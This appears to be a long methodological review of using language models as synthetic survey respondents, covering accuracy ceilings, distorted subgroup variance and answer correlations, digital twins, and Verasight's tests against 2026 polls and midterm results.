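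Researchers often use this test-retest consistency as a ceiling for individual predictions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* compares this ceiling with a language model's accuracy on 68 questions. People matched their own earlier answers 82% of the time on average, and the model matched those answers 76% of the time. The model also tended to do worse on questions that people answered less consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Some of its errors are therefore probably due to ambiguous questions or weakly held opinions, where no method could predict the answers perfectly.

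The model may not have achieved 76/82, or 93%, of what is possible. That calculation ignores the baseline, which is how often predicting the most common answer would be right, and it treats 82% as a limit, which a model can exceed. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of agreeing each time they are asked. Two independent answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, but a model that always predicts "agree" is right 90% of the time. The match rate is lower because both answers vary randomly, while a model can predict the more likely answer every time.

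For yes-or-no questions, an average consistency of 80% implies a maximum accuracy of between 80% and 89%. The maximum is 80% if 60% of people are completely certain and the rest answer at random, and 89% if everyone is equally uncertain. For correlations, the limit is the square root of the test-retest correlation. The same 200 participants' numerical GSS answers had a test-retest correlation of 0.79, so a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.89.

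These calculations assume that the two answers are independent and that opinions don't change in between. If people remember and repeat their first answers, the calculated limit is too high. If they change their minds, it is too low for predictions of their opinions at the time of the first survey. The interval between surveys therefore matters. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, it ranges from ten days in one survey to two years for the GSS.

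Simulated people are much more consistent than real ones. When the researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 twice on the 200 participants' interviews and survey answers, it repeated 95% of its GSS answers. This consistency is fine for predicting each person's most likely answer, but it is a fault if the simulated answers are supposed to vary as real ones do.

Kim and Lee don't report a ceiling for individual predictions, so it is unclear how much room for improvement an AUC of 0.868 leaves. In the earlier example where people's chances of agreeing range evenly from 0 to 1, even a model that predicted every chance exactly would have an AUC of 0.83. The GSS data have a different mix of easy and hard questions, and their ceiling must be higher because the model scored 0.868. The GSS interviewed some of its 2006 respondents again in 2008. Researchers could code their repeated answers in the same way as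 Kim and Lee's data and use them to estimate the ceiling for each question.

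## Subgroups and the spread of opinion

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement. If a model predicts 95% and 5%, its estimate for the whole population is still right, at 50%, because the errors cancel. But its estimate for each group is off by 15 points, and it predicts a gap of 90 points between the groups when the real gap is 60. Predictions of 65% and 35% would also be off by 15 points and give the right total, but the predicted gap would be only 30 points.

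A score for the whole population can't reveal either error. Morris and Leff found errors of about 10 points for the average subgroup despite good overall results. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

### Variance between groups and within them

Variance measures how much answers differ, and it splits into two parts. If group $g$ makes up a share $W_g$ of the population, $p_g$ of its members agree, and $p$ of the whole population agrees, then

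$$p(1-p) = \sum_g W_g\,(p_g-p)^2 + \sum_g W_g\,p_g(1-p_g)$$

The left side is the total variance of a yes-or-no answer. The first sum is the between-group variance, which is large when the groups' shares are far apart. The second sum is the within-group variance, which is large when members of the same group disagree.

| | Agreement in the two groups | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
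| Observed | 80%, 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Exaggerated | 95%, 5% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Compressed | 65%, 35% | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Group membership accounts for 36% of the variance in the real population but 81% in the exaggerated predictions, which make opinions look much easier to predict from group membership than they are. When a question has only two answers, the total variance depends only on the overall share, so a model that gets this share right and exaggerates the differences between groups must understate the disagreement within them by the same amount. On longer scales, a model can understate both, for example by moving everyone's answer towards the middle.

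Kim and Lee compared predicted and observed variance for groups defined by gender, race, age, education and political stance. Their model reproduced the differences between groups well, especially for political stance and education. The predicted standard deviations within groups correlated strongly with the observed ones but were too small for most groups. Kim and Lee connect the small spread with the "uniformity" of language models' answers. They suggest "persona jittering", or slightly varying the prompt, although their own model has no persona prompt to vary.

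The shortfall may come from the calculation instead. For a yes-or-no answer, a group's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$, so a model that predicts the group's share correctly also implies the correct spread. The result changes if a researcher measures the spread of the predicted probabilities, or of predictions made with a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose half of a group has a 0.9 chance of agreeing, the other half has a 0.6 chance, and the model gets every chance right:

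| Calculated from | Share who agree | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 75% | 0.43 |
| Predicted probabilities | 75% | 0.15 |
| Predictions with a cut-off of 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Random draws from the probabilities | 75% | 0.43 |

A cut-off can also distort the differences between groups. If everyone in one group has a 0.6 chance of agreeing and everyone in another has a 0.4 chance, a cut-off of 0.5 turns a gap of 20 points into one of 100. Drawing each answer at random according to its predicted probability avoids both problems. Since Kim and Lee's model does well on the differences between groups, its predictions may be less uniform than the within-group figures indicate.

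Correct variances still don't show that a model can identify which members of a group disagree with the majority. In the opening example, a model could give everyone in the first group a probability of 0.8 and everyone in the second 0.2. Both variances would be right, and the AUC for the question would be 0.80, even though the predictions depend only on group. Within each group, the AUC would be 0.5. A benchmark presented as measuring knowledge of individuals should therefore also report AUC within groups, such as among Democrats only.

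### Whose answers are easier to predict

Kim and Lee computed an AUC for each respondent and compared the averages between groups. For retrodiction, the average AUC was 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for people who hadn't finished high school, and 0.013 higher in the top income bracket than in the lowest. In all three tasks, the model did better for White respondents than for racial minorities, and better for strong partisans than for independents.

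These gaps are small compared with the differences between questions. A gap of 0.028 means about three more correctly ordered pairs in every 100. Some of the gap may come from the per-respondent AUC itself rather than from the model's knowledge of individuals. A model can raise this score by knowing which answers are popular, which helps most for people who share the majority's views. White respondents are a large majority of the GSS sample, so their answers largely determine which answers are popular. Kim and Lee don't control for how closely each group follows the majority. Computing the same gaps for a model that gives everyone the question's population share would show how much this matters.

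Kim and Lee argue that the gaps come from the survey answers and not from bias in the language model's training text. Matrix factorization, which uses no text, produces similar gaps. They attribute the gaps to some groups having more organized sets of opinions. If a person's views on abortion, taxes and policing all follow from one political outlook, a model can predict the rest from a few answers. Research on belief systems has long found this pattern among educated people and partisans.

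The comparison is good evidence that Alpaca's training text is not the main cause, but it doesn't establish that the main cause is how Black respondents' beliefs are organized. As Kim and Lee point out, Black respondents make up only about 14% of the GSS sample each year, so both methods have less data for learning patterns specific to this group. Either scarce data or loosely organized opinions would lower the AUC of both methods in the same way. Training on equal numbers of Black and White respondents would help separate the two explanations.

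Kim and Lee also make the comparison only for imputation and retrodiction. Matrix factorization can't predict answers to unasked questions. Those predictions rely most heavily on the language model, so biased training text could affect them more.

### Exaggerated and flattened groups

Prompted models get their information about groups mostly from text, and an early study found errors in how a model portrayed those groups. In 2023, researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play each of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies of 2016 and 2020. The prompts gave the person's age, race, education, income, party and ideology, among other traits, and asked how warmly that person felt towards various groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall averages were fairly close to the human ones. But simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and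 such errors amounted to 10 to 20 points. The simulated ratings also varied less than the real ones.

Anyone who used such data to plan a survey would have interviewed far too few people. The simulated answers implied that a sample of 33 would give a 99% chance of detecting a change since 2012 in how much more warmly partisans feel towards their own party than towards the other, while the human answers implied a sample of about 300. The simulated data also misrepresented who holds which opinions. In regressions of the ratings on people's traits, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of the coefficients that differed had the opposite sign.

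That model is long out of date, but newer ones still have trouble predicting what groups think. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology use. The models had to answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

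A model can be less accurate than the survey average and still get the differences between groups exactly right. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement. The average, 50%, is 5 points off for each group. Predictions of 65% and 55% are 10 points off for each, but the 10-point gap between them is correct. A benchmark should therefore score the overall level and the differences separately. The models in Ratto's study did poorly on the differences too. They rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and they compressed or exaggerated the gaps depending on the topic. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

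Imam found better results for the direction of group differences in Europe. Across 382 differences larger than sampling noise, the fine-tuned model got the direction right for 84.3%, compared with 79.3% to 82.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and 76.8% for a conventional statistical model based on demographics. The Claude models predicted exactly the national figure for 14% to 20% of the groups, and Imam counts these predictions as half right.

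This test is easier than Ratto's in one important respect, because all three language models received a reference distribution and didn't have to guess the overall level. The test also scores only the direction of each gap, so a model that turned every 5-point gap into a 30-point gap would score 100%. Still, the result suggests that a researcher who already has a national figure can get useful information from a model about which groups lie above or below it.

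*Necessary for What?* (2026), which examined when survey organizations should pass respondents' demographic records to a language model, found that the models made groups look more alike than they are, rather than exaggerating their differences. The models preserved differences in circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. Ratto, by contrast, found that models erased group differences on some questions about access to services and other lived experience. The differences that models preserve seem to depend on the question and the model.

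Exaggeration and flattening could have the same cause. Suppose a model always picks the more common answer in a person's group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, the simulated shares are 100% and 0%, which exaggerates the gap just as a cut-off of 0.5 does. But if 80% and 60% agree, both simulated shares are 100% and the gap disappears. The two parties' shares are often on opposite sides of 50%, which would fit the exaggerated partisans in the early ChatGPT test. None of these studies tests this explanation, but it would be easy to check by separating the questions on which the groups' majorities disagree from the rest.

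### Digital twins that resemble their group

Models can understate the spread of opinion even when they have much more information about each person. Peng and colleagues built digital twins from over 500 answers per person, and the twins still varied less than the real people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' average answer to a question was typically off by 0.35 human standard deviations, which is about as accurate as asking ten randomly chosen people.

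The additional answers made little difference to accuracy. Twins based on 14 demographic traits alone had an accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.748 for twins with the full record, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the demographic twins had a lower average correlation with people's real answers, at 0.145 compared with 0.197.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.132 from the demographic twins' answers, by 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information, and by 0.252 from the real people's answers. The larger gap with the real people is weak evidence of stereotyping. Human answers contain random variation that no twin could predict, so two sets of predictions from the same language model would be closer to each other than to the human answers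 even if both used personal information well. The near-equal accuracy of the full and demographic twins is stronger evidence.

Low variation isn't always a fault in individual predictions. If predictions correlate at 0.2 with people's answers, their squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is a fifth of the standard deviation of the answers.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, as in Kim and Lee's results. But they were also more accurate for political moderates, while Kim and Lee's model did best for strong partisans. This may be because the studies used different scores. Peng and colleagues measure the distance between the predicted and actual answers, so predictions near the middle score well for moderates. Kim and Lee use AUC, which measures ranking, and ranking is easier when someone's opinions follow a consistent pattern.

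Better information about people may reduce these distortions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* applies Peng and colleagues' tests to other simulations. Simulations built from people's own detailed accounts matched the participants' answers 70% to 73% of the time, more often than they matched the answers of the model given no personal information. Simulations built from personas still showed strong stereotyping, and their answers matched those of simulations given only demographic information 75% of the time.

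### Correlations between answers

A model can get every question's share right in every group and still misrepresent how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose the two groups from the opening example answer two questions. On each question, 80% of one group and 20% of the other agree, and the two answers are unrelated within each group. The table compares the real answers with the exaggerated predictions of 95% and 5%, and with answers drawn separately for each question without regard to the person.

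| | Real answers | Exaggerated groups | Drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the first statement | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agree with the second statement | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agree with both | 34% | 45% | 25% |
| Agree with only one | 32% | 10% | 50% |
| Agree with neither | 34% | 45% | 25% |
| Correlation between the answers | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0 |

The exaggerated predictions describe a public in which hardly anyone holds a mixed set of views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites evidence that language models answer "too consistently" in this way. Drawing each answer separately instead makes opinions look unconnected.

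Kim and Lee propose using the predictions for "correlational analysis". If that means relating people's answers to each other, their accurate population shares can't justify it, because all three columns of the table have the correct shares. Even if the probabilities are well calibrated, a researcher who treated them as answers could greatly overestimate the correlation. For example, if a model gives everyone in the first group a probability of 0.8 on both questions and everyone in the second 0.2, the probabilities correlate at 1, while the real answers correlate at 0.36.

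Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found that a method can match human answer shares better than another method does but match the correlations between answers less well. They simulated answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey for ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One method prompted Phi-3, a small language model, to answer as a member of the group. The other used OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. OpinionGPT's shares were closer to the human shares for eight of the ten groups.

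For each pair of questions, Williams and colleagues then checked whether the groups with higher average answers to one also had higher average answers to the other. They compared the pattern of these correlations with the pattern in the human data. A score of 1 means the two patterns agree perfectly.

| | Similarity to the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Human averages, randomly rearranged between groups | −0.004 |
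| OpinionGPT | 0.090 |
| Prompted Phi-3 | 0.158 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 |

Both methods came much closer to the random baseline than to the human ceiling. But the correlations are between the averages of ten overlapping groups, not between the answers of individuals. The models answered each question separately, so there were no simulated people whose answers to two questions could be compared. Phi-3 is also too small to show how a leading model would do.

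A test of individuals' answers can also miss the problem if it combines all the correlations into one number. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) used a baseline that reproduces the share for each question but draws every answer independently. This baseline got about as good a correlation score as a second human sample. This can happen when most pairs of survey questions are only weakly correlated, because a correlation of zero is then nearly right for most pairs. The study therefore checks whether simulated respondents' whole sets of answers resemble those of real respondents. In its main tests, the language models' synthetic populations all did worse than the independent baseline.

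*Plausible but Not Valid* uses both an independent baseline and a copula, which help locate a model's errors. A model that scores worse than the independent baseline on the distribution of answers is predicting the shares themselves poorly. A model that does no better than the copula on correlations adds nothing to the patterns already in the human data.

One remedy is to learn the share of people who choose each option separately from which answers occur together. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned one language model on single answers to predict the shares, and another on complete questionnaires to learn the combinations. The second model generates 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated respondent. The method then reweights whole questionnaires until the shares match the first model's predictions. This is the same procedure as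 raking survey weights, and it changes how often each questionnaire appears but not the answers in it.

To check the connections, Huang and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer questions about the same trait. For $k$ questions with answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_k$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(Y_j)}{\text{Var}\left(\sum_j Y_j\right)}\right)$$

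When answers rise and fall together, their total varies more than it would if they were independent, and alpha is higher. In the two-question example, alpha is 0.53 for the real answers, 0.90 for the exaggerated groups and 0 for answers drawn independently.

The table gives results for a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on European Social Survey questions about personal values, with respondents from countries absent from the training data. Lower numbers are better in every column.

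| Method | Average error in alpha | Divergence, single questions | Divergence, combinations of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.625 | 0.084 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuned on single questions | 0.493 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Fine-tuned on questions in sequence | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Combined method | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

Fine-tuning on single questions gives accurate shares but a very large error in alpha, partly because the method draws each answer separately, so only the respondent's background connects them. Fine-tuning on questions in sequence, where the model is given a person's earlier answers, largely corrects the connections between answers but makes the shares less accurate. The combined method does well on both.

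The combined method's advantage is smaller when the questions concern values that were absent from training. In the countries used for training, its error in alpha for these questions was 0.078, compared with 0.084 for training in sequence. Different patterns of answers can produce the same alpha, so the divergence for combinations of answers is the stronger test. The combined method still did much better on that measure, at 0.021 compared with 0.047.

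The method needs complete questionnaires from real people, though not necessarily many. When it was trained on 1,000 questionnaires, the error in alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for a model fine-tuned on single questions from the same respondents. The two were equally accurate on population shares.

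## Prompted models against new polls and elections

A language model can't have memorized the result of a poll or election held after its training ended. New results are therefore the cleanest test of prompted models, provided that the models have no web access and researchers record their predictions before anyone knows the results.

Even so, a new result may be easy to predict. A president's approval rating rarely changes much in a month, so a model can come close to the latest poll by repeating older ones. Questions about recent events, or about subjects pollsters have rarely covered, are harder. Elections have an official count with no sampling error, but a model has to predict who will vote as well as whom they prefer.

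Much of the recent evidence comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so benefits if synthetic respondents do badly. After the 2026 midterms, Verasight advertised that national polls using its data came within about 2 points of the House vote, while polling averages missed by more than 4. Verasight does publish the prompts and question wording in its reports on synthetic respondents, which makes the tests easier for others to repeat.

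### Newly written survey questions

In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then put them to 2,000 US adults. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), the fourth report in the firm's series, compares the results with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model answered once for each real respondent, from a prompt that gave the person's demographics, ideology, party and 2024 vote.

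On the 52 questions that allowed a single answer, the predicted share for each option was off by 14.5 percentage points on average. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The model did well where party largely determines the answer, with an error of 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests. It was off by 30 points on people's experiences of inadequate medical care, which are hard to predict from a profile of demographics and politics.

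Results were so poor on questions that let people select several answers that Morris and Leff left those questions out of these averages. GPT-5.2 never selected 24 of the 77 options in such questions, including one that 40% of the human respondents chose.

Morris and Leff also conclude that the model pulls its predictions towards the middle, but the predictions were probably too extreme. Their evidence is that a line fitted to the predicted shares, with the observed shares on the horizontal axis, has a slope of 0.82. Even well-calibrated predictions have a slope below 1 on those axes. With an average error of 14.5 points, the predicted shares must vary more than the observed ones unless the observed shares have a standard deviation above about 24 points. A standard deviation that large is unlikely for questions with about six options each, where the average share is only 17%.

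Extreme predictions are also a main finding of the Pew Research Center study published on September 30, 2026, which compared digital twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls. Smith writes that the twins portrayed some answers as nearly universal. A pollster who relied on them could report a consensus on an issue that divides the public.

Smith notes that the errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. Small samples may explain some of the error for Black adults, but not much of the error for Republicans, who are a large part of any national sample.

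### Verasight's strongest attempt

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to give the method its best chance. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records, which include age, race, education and income but no political views. They then used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 received each person's full profile and gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions. They weighted the synthetic sample like an ordinary poll.

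The average error across the 16 questions was 6.6 points per answer option. It was only 1.8 points on the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress, and 2.1 on approval of President Trump. To see how accurate a real poll would be, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 of their human respondents and compared each draw with the full set. On these two questions, the synthetic results were nearly as close to the full set as the draws were.

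Errors per option are hard to compare between questions with different numbers of options. Multiplying the error by half the number of options gives the proportion of answers that would have to move to match the human results:

| Question | Options | Error per option, in points | Answers that would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic ballot | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
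| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high incomes | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
| Federal budget priorities | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Voting for a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The prediction on deportation has a larger average error per option than the one on taxes, but it assigns fewer answers to the wrong option. The generic ballot's average error of 1.8 points could also include a sizeable error in the margin between the parties. If the model overstated one party by 2.7 points, understated the other by 2.7 and got "don't know" exactly right, the average error would be 1.8 points, but the margin would be off by 5.4.

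The prompt also gave the model part of the answer by telling it to expect 2% to 5% "don't know" on presidential approval and vote choice, and 18% to 35% on less familiar policies. For the two most accurate predictions, this nearly fixed the share of one of the three options.

The other two options were also fairly easy to predict. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in both answers, and the profiles included all three. A regression fitted to the earlier interviews could probably have predicted the answers just as well. The Venezuela question was hard. The strike took place after GPT-5.4's training, and although the question described it, the profiles didn't show how closely people had followed the news.

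The model's predictions were much less accurate for party groups than for the nation as a whole, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model made Democrats and Republicans too similar, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

How Verasight built the profiles may be partly responsible. Morris and colleagues estimated party, ideology and past vote with separate models, each based on demographics and location. Unless something else linked the three estimates, the sample would contain too many unlikely combinations, such as conservative Democrats and Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris. The answers generated for these profiles would pull each party's average towards the middle, even if the language model interpreted every profile correctly.

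Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error to the estimated traits and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. This subtraction isn't valid because the 3.6 points are the error in the national distribution of traits such as party, and that error may cause a larger or smaller one in answers about tariffs or Venezuela. Giving GPT-5.4 the real traits of people who had answered all 16 questions would separate the two sources properly.

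### Why more synthetic respondents don't help

Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced Verasight's average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, the part of the error that stays the same however many respondents there are. For an estimate from $n$ independent respondents, the expected squared error is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

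where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their answers. Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

Suppose half the population supports a policy, and a synthetic sample of yes-or-no answers overstates support by 6 percentage points on average. The table compares the synthetic sample's typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) with that of an unbiased random sample of people.

| Respondents | Typical error, unbiased human sample | Typical error, synthetic sample | Stated margin of error |
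|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6.4 points | ±4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 6.0 | ±1.4 |

The last column gives the usual margin of error for a random sample, which is misleading for the synthetic sample. With 500 synthetic respondents, the interval around the estimate includes the true figure about a quarter of the time, instead of the intended 95%. With 5,000, it almost never does, because adding synthetic respondents narrows the interval around a wrong estimate.

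Real polls face the same limit when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

### Fourteen Senate races

The results of the 2026 midterm elections could not have been in any model's training data. Verasight finalized its forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote and later evaluated them in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). For each state, it drew 1,000 profiles from a table of 21 million voter types, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each simulated person was to vote for each candidate.

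The table compares these forecasts with polling averages from the same day. Errors are measured in the margin between the two main candidates. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. The last row is calculated from the other figures and shows how much the errors varied between races after removing the average lean.

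| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| RMSE | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| RMSE without the average lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |

An error in the margin is twice the error in each candidate's share of the two-party vote. If a forecast is 52 to 48 and the result is 56 to 44, each share is off by 4 points and the margin by 8. An 8.3-point error in the margin therefore means an error of about 4.2 points in each share, which is the better figure to compare with errors on survey questions.

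The synthetic forecasts were less accurate on every measure, but 14 races are too few to show that polling averages are generally better. The two methods differ by one race in how many winners they called correctly, and random guessing would get at least nine of 14 right 21% of the time. Their average lean differs by 1.9 points, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 2.2 points if their errors were unrelated. The errors are probably correlated, which would make a race-by-race comparison more precise, but the result would still come from one election.

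The races also weren't independent tests. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, examined the final polls by five organizations in six toss-up races and found that every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. When a national swing moves many races the same way, 14 results contain much less information than 14 independent results would. A method that leaned Republican in 2026 might lean Democratic in another year.

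Human pollsters also differed widely in accuracy. In Stevenson's comparison, the average error in the margin was 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena, and 7.15 for Emerson. These were final polls, and Emerson covered only four of the six races, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Verasight's. But because real polls vary this much, a synthetic method could do worse than the polling average but better than some pollsters.

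Verasight found the largest errors among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. The synthetic respondents usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size. The correlation with the CNN Voter Poll was 0.79 for these differences. This could happen if the method relied heavily on the 2024 vote and missed part of the change since then. A useful baseline would be each state's 2024 result, shifted by the national change in the polls. If this baseline did as well as GPT-6-sol, the language model would have added nothing to the data used to build the profiles.

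### An estimate of the House vote

In another study of the same midterms, synthetic voters leaned in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), published in a journal of the American Political Science Association, simulated one week of polling for the House elections. Each synthetic voter had a biography and memories of important events, and some also saw news. The language model then followed a sequence of steps, based on research into how people answer survey questions, to decide whether each person would vote and for whom. A statistical model combined the answers into national and district estimates.

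The national estimate was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Profiles based only on demographics had underestimated the Democratic lead relative to the polls. The additional detail moved the estimate in the right direction, but 10 points too far. Jonaitis and colleagues describe leftward bias as a persistent challenge.

The estimate looks better when compared with the election result. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) put the Democrats on track to win the House vote by about 14 points, with counting still under way. Against that margin, the synthetic estimate was nearly 5 points too high and the polling average about 5 points too low. A researcher using polls as the benchmark would have greatly overestimated the synthetic voters' error.

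This is one estimate of one national margin, made in a year when the polls happened to understate the Democrats, so it doesn't show that the method is as accurate as polling. If the polls had been right, an estimate 10 points away from them would have been 10 points wrong. Jonaitis and colleagues say their comparisons don't conclusively establish predictive accuracy.

Morris, who co-wrote the Verasight reports, argues that most high-quality samples represented the public's politics fairly well and that most of the polls' error came from the pollsters' models of who would vote. If he is right, a synthetic sample could reproduce public opinion exactly and still get the election result wrong.

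### The best results for the method

Reproducing a past election is weaker evidence for synthetic respondents than predicting a new one. Yu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to reproduce the 2020 presidential election, according to Verasight's first report. The model's state results correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, and it picked the right winner. But the election result was already public and may have been in the training text. States also vote similarly from one presidential election to the next, so repeating the 2016 results would give a very high correlation too.

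The evidence is stronger for predictions of individual answers. *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of this research, lists a study by Park and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4o simulated 1,052 people and reached a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85 on the GSS. Normalised accuracy divides the model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers, so the score doesn't mean that 85% of the predictions were right. The simulations were based on long interviews with the same people. The study therefore shows that a model can predict further answers from what somebody has already said, which is useful for shortening a survey but still requires respondents.

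*Synthetic respondents*, another overview, describes a 2025 market research test in which simulated consumers ranked personal care products. They achieved 90% of the reliability that people show when they repeat the task. The simulated answers varied too little to estimate how much people liked each product, so the result supports using simulated consumers to choose between products, but not to predict what share of people would buy one.

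Verasight's results for the generic ballot and presidential approval are among the best evidence for the method, particularly because the company has an interest in finding that it doesn't work. But pollsters measure both constantly, so a client can already find a recent figure for either.

### Prompts, models and settings

The choice of model, prompt and profile information can change the results of a synthetic sample considerably. In Verasight's first test, the error on presidential approval and the generic ballot ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large survey of American voters and also found substantial differences between models, as well as severe sensitivity to the wording of the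 prompt.

More information about each person doesn't always help. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* switched to GPT-5, prompted it to reason step by step, and added each person's voting record and view of Trump's tariffs. Predictions for the generic ballot improved, but those for Trump's approval got worse.

In their later test, Morris and colleagues reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points by having the model reason through each profile before answering. Replacing GPT-5.4 with its smaller version or combining GPT with Claude made little difference. Adding current news made most predictions worse, because the model applied the same summary of public opinion to every simulated person, which made their answers too similar.

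Predictions on the harder questions, especially those about recent events, also improved when the researchers asked the model directly for the national percentages and moved the simulated answers halfway towards them. The result is then partly a direct national estimate, so a good score is no longer evidence that the simulated individuals are realistic.

*Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (2024), the study in which ChatGPT exaggerated partisans' feelings, also found that the same prompt gave significantly different answers over three months. Companies can update the model behind a service, so researchers need to record the exact version they used. Even then, they may be unable to repeat the test once the company withdraws that version.

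This flexibility can produce impressive scores by chance. Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of model and prompt on a poll with a known result. Suppose also that the combinations' errors are independent, centered on zero and have a standard deviation of 6 points. The average combination is off by 4.8 points, but the best of the 20 is typically off by only about 0.4. If the best one succeeded by luck, its expected error on the next poll is still 4.8 points. Real combinations share many of their errors, so choosing the best would usually reduce the error less, but its score would still exaggerate how well the method works on a new question.

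Verasight's Senate test avoided this problem by fixing the forecasts before the election. Peng and colleagues pre-registered their comparisons between digital twins and people, specifying them in advance. If a poll is already public, researchers can choose the prompt and settings using one set of questions, then report the score on another set, along with the results of every combination they tried.

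## What a score says about a model's grasp of public opinion

A high score shows that a model's predictions match survey answers, but not necessarily that the model has learned what the public believes. The information may come from the survey instead of the language model, and a survey answer doesn't always express a belief.

### What the language model contributes

In Kim and Lee's system, the language model only represents the wording of questions, and everything about people comes from their survey answers. Kim and Lee tried three language models, which shows how much depends on this component:

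| Language model | Parameters | AUC, imputation | AUC, retrodiction | AUC, unasked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.4 billion | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.573 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.661 |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.701 |

On imputation and retrodiction, the choice of language model changes AUC by no more than 0.008, and matrix factorization, which uses no language model, scores nearly as well on imputation. High scores on these two tasks are evidence that people's answers follow regular patterns, but almost no evidence about what a language model has learned from its training text.

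For unasked questions, AUC rises by 0.128 from RoBERTa-large to Alpaca. Kim and Lee attribute the improvement to model size. But GPT-J and Alpaca are nearly the same size and their AUCs still differ by 0.040, so differences in training probably matter too.

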